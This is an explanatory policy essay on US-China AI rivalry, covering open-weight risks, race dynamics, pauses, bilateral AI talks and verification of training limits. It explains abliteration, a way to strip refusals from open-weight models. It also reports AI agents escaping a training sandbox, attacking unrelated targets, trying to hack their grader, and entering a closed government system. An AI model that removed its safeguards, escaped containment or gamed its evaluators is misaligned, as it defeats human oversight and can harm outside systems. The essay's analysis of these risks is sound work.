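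Political training may also have side effects that an ordinary test would miss. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the American security company CrowdStrike reports asking R1 to write software, with irrelevant details about the customer added to some prompts. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27% when the prompt said the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental result of training than deliberate sabotage. Either way, a business that tested R1 only on neutral requests would underestimate the risk.

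### Why published weights are hard to govern

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse some requests and also runs software that screens requests and answers. An open-weight model comes without that software, and anyone who downloads it can also remove its trained refusals.

The obvious method is more training, with examples in which the model answers harmful requests. The House committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Another method, known as abliteration, needs no training. Researchers found in 2024 that refusal in many open-weight models depends largely on a single direction in the lists of numbers that pass between layers. If h is such a list and r is the refusal direction, with length 1, the user replaces h with

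h′ = h − (h · r) r

This removes the part of h that points along r. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model loses much of its tendency to refuse but keeps most of its abilities. CAISI did not try this on GLM-5.2, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as CAISI's results show.

Governments also cannot order an open-weight model offline, as happened with Claude Fable 5. They can remove a download page, but not the copies people have already made. They could instead regulate the cloud companies that run the largest models. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about ten Nvidia H200s, so most users have to rent machines. Regulating cloud companies works less well for smaller models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would fit on two H200s at the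 same compression.

Attackers already use Chinese open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committee. The hackers might have succeeded without the tool, but the developer of a closed model could have looked for their accounts and shut them down.

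Open weights help defenders as well. A hospital or small software company can use them to search its own systems for flaws without applying for access to a restricted American model. Much of the risk depends on how long defenders have before attackers get the same tools. Open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

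### How Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Since users can remove a model's refusals, a developer may do better not to teach it the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained on all the data. Constantin reported the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

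| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Additional training had raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

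Hacking is hard to separate from programming, because a model that learns to find and repair faults in a large program also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. The cuts also could not remove what Kimi K3 had learned in pretraining, because K3.1 Pro, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, is K3 with more post-training.

Filtering training data from the start may give longer-lasting protection. In 2025, researchers at UK AISI and the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI removed material about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of several small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such material. The method may work better for biology than for hacking, because biology depends more on specific facts.

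Moonshot's restraint also had a limited effect on attackers, who could instead download V4.1 Flash, which scored slightly higher. Still, Moonshot measured a dangerous ability, gave up some performance to reduce it and published the results, including an unflattering comparison with its earlier model. The figures come from an in-house test, but outsiders have been able to examine the released model since 4 November.

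### Published safety practices

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners took part in the testing. Z.ai then released the model under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, and can withdraw that access later.

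The AI Safety Index, the best-known comparison of developers' wider practices, is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, up from an F in July, and Alibaba a D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also received a D, so the grades differed more between the top three developers and the rest than between American and Chinese companies.

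The index relies heavily on what companies publish. By the end of 2025, all five American companies in it, but none of the three Chinese ones, had a public framework that names dangerous abilities and describes how the company would respond if a model acquired them. A company may take precautions without announcing them, but then outsiders can't hold the company to them.

In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as much better with the filter DeepSeek uses in its service. It also acknowledged that further training could undo the protections in the published model. OpenAI went further before releasing gpt-oss by training copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that they stayed below its threshold for high risk.

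The index did not grade Baidu. In December 2024, Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and 14 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous behaviour, maintain safety teams and be open about risks. American and other developers, along with Zhipu, had made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul seven months earlier. Neither set of commitments includes a penalty for breaking it.

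## Whether the rivalry makes developers less careful

Competition gives AI developers a reason to spend less time on safety, a pressure researchers call race dynamics. Anthropic and OpenAI still delayed or paused some of their work in 2026. American companies face this pressure from one another as well as from China, and the leading American companies are usually closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors.

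### A formal model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how careful competing teams would be if the first to build a very powerful AI took the whole prize. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

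A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. If μ is small, a less capable team can easily overtake a more capable one by being less careful.

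Suppose there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or the other's. This is less odd than it sounds, because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, whenever the change turns a loss into a win. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The two effects balance when

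se/μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ/(2e)

Safety can't exceed 1, so each team chooses the smaller of 1 and μ/(2e), where μ is the spread and e is the enmity. If both are 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. If the spread falls to 0.4, the safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity would then double the safety level to 0.4. More competitors lower the safety level, because the 2 in the formula is the number of teams. With e = 1 and a spread of 1, five teams would each choose a safety level of only 0.2.

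### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the greatest risks when they know something about who is ahead. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams.

| Spread μ | Enmity e | Disaster if neither capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
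| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams know both capabilities, the more capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.1 has a safety level of only 0.1, because if it took more care, the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. Two random capabilities differ on average by a third of their range, μ, so when e and μ are both 1, the winner's safety level averages one-third, compared with one-half when neither team knows either capability.

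A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, since it will probably lose otherwise. A strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The danger comes from races in which both teams happen to be weak.

Benchmarks show American and Chinese developers how close they are to each other. By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, news of a near tie, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's score in October 2026, is more dangerous than news of a long American lead. This does not justify abolishing the tests, because governments also use them to find dangerous abilities and could not check an agreed limit without them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

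### What the model leaves out

The assumption that one developer wins a single prize has so far fit the AI industry badly. Developers release new models every few months, several of them share the market, and a company that is second in one quarter may lead in the next. This makes a small lead less valuable, so developers have less reason to sacrifice precautions for it. The assumption would become more realistic if AI took over most AI research, because a developer with a slightly better model could then improve it faster than its competitors could improve theirs.

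In the model of the race, only the winner's carelessness matters, but a weaker system can also do harm, as in the reported use of a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks.

Safety work also doesn't always slow a developer down. Post-training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful as well as safer, and few businesses want an agent that gives away passwords. Accidents can also delay developers. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Better containment might have prevented the pause.

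Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, while a real developer may wrongly believe its system is safe. It also excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. The 50% and 80% figures are therefore not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that the danger falls when there are fewer competitors, less hostility and a smaller reward for skipping precautions.

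### The argument that a lead buys time

Many supporters of export controls argue that the United States needs a long lead so that its companies have time to be careful. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because policymakers tightened controls on computing power and disrupted distillation. In the other, policymakers failed to do so, and China is competitive near the frontier.

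In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wants developers to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that Washington has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose.

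The race model supports part of this argument, since a team with a larger known lead can be more careful. But the lead that matters is over the nearest competitor, so a long American lead over China gives OpenAI no extra time if Anthropic is right behind it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

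Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Without such an agreement, a wider lead over China may give American companies more room to race one another.

Amodei also believes that a leading company can improve its competitors' behaviour through a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, pushes others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but considers Anthropic's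 record good enough to justify the strategy. The recruitment evidence is his own account, and nobody can observe how fast the others would have moved without Anthropic.

### The argument that a lead invites sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state trying to gain overwhelming power through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. A rival could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this threat mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack because the other could destroy it in return.

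If they are right, a very large lead is dangerous for the country that holds it. China could tolerate American models some months ahead of its own, but not an American project that threatened to make Chinese defences useless. Fear of sabotage would discourage both countries from a sudden bid for dominance, and a state would gain less by cutting safety measures to achieve it first.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious weakness. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to mistake, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government would have to guess how close the other side was. A false alarm could start a war. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a better training algorithm. If a developer spread its work over many sites or copied the finished weights elsewhere, bombing one data centre might achieve little.

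Supporters can reply that a state doesn't need certainty to be deterred. A developer that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a few large sites has much to lose even from a delay. Hendrycks and his colleagues also want the two sides to make their intentions and responses clearer, which would reduce the risk of a false alarm. The theory is hard to test, because a successful covert attack on a training run could look like an ordinary software fault.

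The two arguments support different policies. If a lead over China makes AI development safer, Washington should make that lead as long as possible. If a lead provokes attacks, Washington should also convince Beijing that it won't use the lead to dominate China. That is difficult while American companies and officials describe the competition as a race for supremacy.

### The argument that the race is a convenient story

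Some critics suspect that the people who describe the race exaggerate it for their own benefit. Edelman thinks Washington often invokes a race to justify policies after the fact. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei, who warns about the race while his company, Anthropic, is winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf still considers the race real, and he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He concludes that the companies shouldn't set the pace.

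In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the danger from China more directly. He accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but he says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would gravely threaten the world. In his view, Amodei would need to explain which abilities matter, how large an advantage would be decisive and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, even its American owners may not be able to control it.

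A claim that benefits a company may still be true, but the benefit is a reason to check it. People who want slower AI development also report pressure not to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers and would lose money if progress slowed.

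Belief in a race can also create one. If Beijing expects American companies to cut corners to get ahead, Chinese companies have a reason to do the same, even if the expectation was wrong at first. The critics' best point is that, although the competition for better models and customers is real, there is much less evidence that the first country to reach some level of ability would gain a permanent advantage.

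### What happened to precautions in 2026

The clearest case of rivalry with China weakening a precaution came from the government, when Trump rejected the 90-day review of new models because he wanted to protect the American lead. But Washington was still willing to restrict an American company despite the rivalry, and it soon imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Amodei has said that the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster development leaves less time for testing unless testing speeds up too, though it does not prove that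 the company is less careful.

Amodei had come to think the industry should slow down, partly because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next AI and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet.

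His September plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. At the time, Anthropic committed only to the first step. This is consistent with a race, because evaluators take up staff time but needn't delay a model, while the steps that would slow development depended on others joining.

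Anthropic went further in November, announcing that it had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It mainly wanted to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

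Outsiders can do little to check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving models to safety work. He suspected that stronger defences against distillation had made American companies less worried about China. If that guess is right, the delay gives some support to the argument that a lead lets developers be more careful.

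### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the postponed run can use them when it begins.

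A waiting period could achieve more. Amodei proposes that a developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The AI Futures Project projects these median delays if the rule applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
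|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model for a later milestone, AI far beyond human ability. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays build up because each new AI model has to wait, but researchers can meanwhile use the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

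These forecasts depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. They also measure only the time gained, not how well a developer uses it. Six weeks of security work could be worth far more than two or three days if it prevents a theft, because a stolen frontier model would erase the American lead over whoever received it.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

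On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed a different way to reduce the pressure. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ask laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI argues that careful laboratories will fall behind without shared rules, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

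The race model shows why such an agreement could help and why it would be fragile. Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, with e = 1 and a spread of 0.4. Without an agreement, each chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an expected result of 0.1, because it wins half the time and succeeds in one-fifth of those cases. If both agree on complete safety, each team's expected result rises to 0.5. But a team that secretly lowers its safety level to 0.8 wins 87.5% of the time, which raises its expected result to 0.7 and cuts the other team's to 0.125. Each team therefore has a reason to break an agreement that benefits both, unless somebody can check that they are keeping it.

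OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. At 50% the perplexity is 2, so a lower number means better prediction. The measure is simple and needs no test questions, but it mainly reflects pretraining. In July 2026 DeepSeek made V4 Flash much more capable through post-training alone, and a limit based on perplexity could have missed that improvement.

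OpenAI suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but Constantin noted that OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until the companies settle these details, the proposal does not restrict OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than the September pause.

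An agreement among American companies would remove the pressure they put on one another, but not the pressure from China. If they all stopped at a limit and Chinese developers continued to progress, Chinese models would reach that limit after a time equal to their lag behind American models.

### How long a pause the American lead could pay for

If one American company pauses, the United States loses little of its lead over China, because that lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it. If Anthropic stops for six weeks while OpenAI and Google continue, it loses ground mainly to them. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason for a single company not to pause, though it is a good reason for the US government to think carefully before stopping all of them.

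For a pause by all American developers, the cost depends on how fast China advances in the meantime. If Chinese developers continue at a fraction f of their usual speed, a pause of P months reduces the lead by

f × P months

With f = 1, a three-month pause would erase a lead of three months, the most recent public estimate for open-weight models. It would take an eight-month pause to erase the eight-month lead that CAISI measured over DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows how much of each lead various delays would use up if every American developer adopted them and Chinese developers did not slow down.

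| Delay to American progress | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (estimated effect of Anthropic's postponed training run) | 3% | 1% |
| 6 weeks (complete stop) | 46% | 17% |
| 126 days (estimated effect of a 60-day waiting period) | 138% | 52% |
| 1 year | 400% | 150% |

China would probably slow down somewhat during an American pause, because its developers learn from American research and, if the accusations are true, from the outputs of American models. If China advanced at half speed, an eight-month American lead would last through a 16-month pause. But nobody has measured how much China would slow down, and the effect would probably shrink during a long pause as Chinese developers moved past what they could copy. Unreleased American models may make the true lead longer than the measured one.

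Amodei believes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. With an eight-month lead, the United States could stop for a year without falling behind only if China advanced at no more than two-thirds of its usual speed, or one-third for a two-year stop. With a three-month lead, the limits would be a quarter and an eighth. Slowing down would use up the lead more gradually than stopping, but it would allow the same total delay.

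Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slower development, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree about how much time safety research needs and whether an American pause would persuade Beijing to slow down.

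## What the two governments have discussed and agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit how either country trains or releases models. Their most specific joint commitment dates from 2024, when both promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

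### The talks of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards that its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over those restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

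The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where in 2024 each co-sponsored a nonbinding resolution introduced by the other. The American resolution was on safe AI, and the Chinese one was on helping poorer countries develop AI.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It still allows AI to analyse radar data or recommend a strike to a president with only minutes to decide. It required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its weapons and neither offered to let the other inspect its command systems.

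### The 2026 summits in Beijing and Washington

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, promoted the visit as a set of historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

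Stanford University's DigiChina project called the promise of the new channels uncertain in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. But Fudan University researchers called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place in New York in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, 华尔街见闻 reported. China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Diplomats and national security officials had led the earlier talks in Geneva. The officials who negotiate tariffs now also handle AI, which makes it easier for either side to link the two.

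The governments published the results of the Washington summit on 25 and 26 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the same two items but calls the technology AI.

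The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and that Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with it. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while Trump uses it for AI in general. A government could later use this difference to argue that an incident with an ordinary model fell outside the agreement.

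### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents considered national security threats, Stan reported. The published texts don't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it also unclear what each side would tell the other. The governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

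In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident in the other for an attack.

In an accident during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics system that were closed to the public. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, Washington would have revealed both a weakness in that system and the ability of an American model by warning Beijing. If Washington had kept quiet and Beijing had discovered the intrusion, Chinese officials might have thought American intelligence was responsible. Washington could have warned Beijing only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it promptly.

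A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which could help if they use it.

Kyle Chan suggested that cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but by 17 November the governments had not announced a date.

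### The Shenzhen summit and military AI

On 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November.

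The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should start without a human. Under the last version, AI could choose every target once a human had ordered the operation.

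China's official account does not confirm any of these versions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the report by the state news agency Xinhua. According to the report, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. This principle is compatible with Bessent's account, and Xi may have said more in private. However, China has not publicly committed itself to the military understanding the way it committed in Lima to human control of nuclear weapons.

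| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI", except when reporting Trump's words in Shenzhen |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Not listed in September or after Shenzhen |
| Human control of AI in general | Expected by Bessent as a subject for talks | A principle Xi stated at both summits |
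| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

### Trump's objection to global rules

Trump has supported talks with China while opposing new restrictions. Before the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). In Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation, saying it could hamper innovation.

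Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue in September but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan reported that Washington has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. These positions allow the two countries to exchange warnings or testing methods but would rule out an international body with power over American laboratories.

Xi wants more coordination, but he has not proposed a specific limit on American or Chinese models at these summits. After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders would use the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). CBS News reported that the summit had produced no breakthrough, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from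 escalating.

### China's proposed world organisation

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to share technology, align national rules and help poorer countries use AI. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

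An organisation without the United States could not restrain the leading American developers, but it could shape how its members buy, test and regulate AI. Many of those members already have reasons to choose cheap Chinese models. Washington therefore sees the proposal, which Beijing describes as inclusive governance, as a way for a competitor to gain influence.

### Chinese official warnings about catastrophic risk

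For several years Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. In November 2023 China, the United States and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published a safety framework that describes AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans.

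*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, went further in a November 2026 essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

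The essay is better evidence of official concern than a diplomatic speech would be, because party officials are among the journal's main readers. But it does not bind any ministry or company, and it supports Beijing's case for a new global organisation. A rule that stopped a Chinese developer from training or releasing a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence.

### Whether Beijing uses safety talks to weaken chip controls

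Sceptics in Washington suspect that China discusses AI safety mainly to get American restrictions lifted. China's statements give this view some support. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for human control of AI but also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". In Geneva, Chinese officials complained about the restrictions. In September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

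But Beijing has kept talking without getting what it wants. The September agreement did not relax any chip controls, and Washington restricted remote access to American chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, yet Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. China has also limited its own imports of Nvidia's H200, so it may value permission to buy more chips less than the sceptics assume.

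A government can fear uncontrolled AI and resent export controls at the same time. The suspicion gives American negotiators good reason to keep the two subjects apart, but little reason to refuse talks on incidents, which require no concession on chips. Washington has other aims in the talks too. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May that the United States would write its own "best practices" and "values" into AI safeguards and spread them to the world.

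### What a binding limit on training would need

A treaty limiting training would first need a quantity both sides can measure. The number of operations used to train a model is the obvious choice, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations per model, and each Nvidia H100 sustained 400 trillion operations per second. Reaching that limit would take about 32,000 H100s running for three months.

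As training methods became more efficient, negotiators would have to lower the limit or add tests of what models can do. They would also have to decide how to count post-training, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers.

Each government would also need to know how many chips the other has. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but 32,000 H100s and their share of server and network equipment would use only about 45 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the power in use at Huawei's Horinger campus. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for Horinger's computing capacity is also about four times the lower end. That range is far too wide to tell whether a site's owner has broken a limit, so inspectors would have to go inside.

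### How one verification scheme would work

Yonadav Shavit (2023), then a researcher at Harvard University, described how inspectors could check a training limit without taking developers' models or data in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The title refers to a language model from Google DeepMind. His scheme has five main steps:

1. Manufacturers and buyers report where advanced chips go, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.
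2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and stores a hash, a short code calculated from them. Changing the parameters changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the parameters from it.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the parameters saved along the way.
4. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which recorded run produced each one.
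5. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the run on computers that both sides trust. If they arrive at the next saved copy, the record is probably genuine, and they can calculate from it how many operations the run used.

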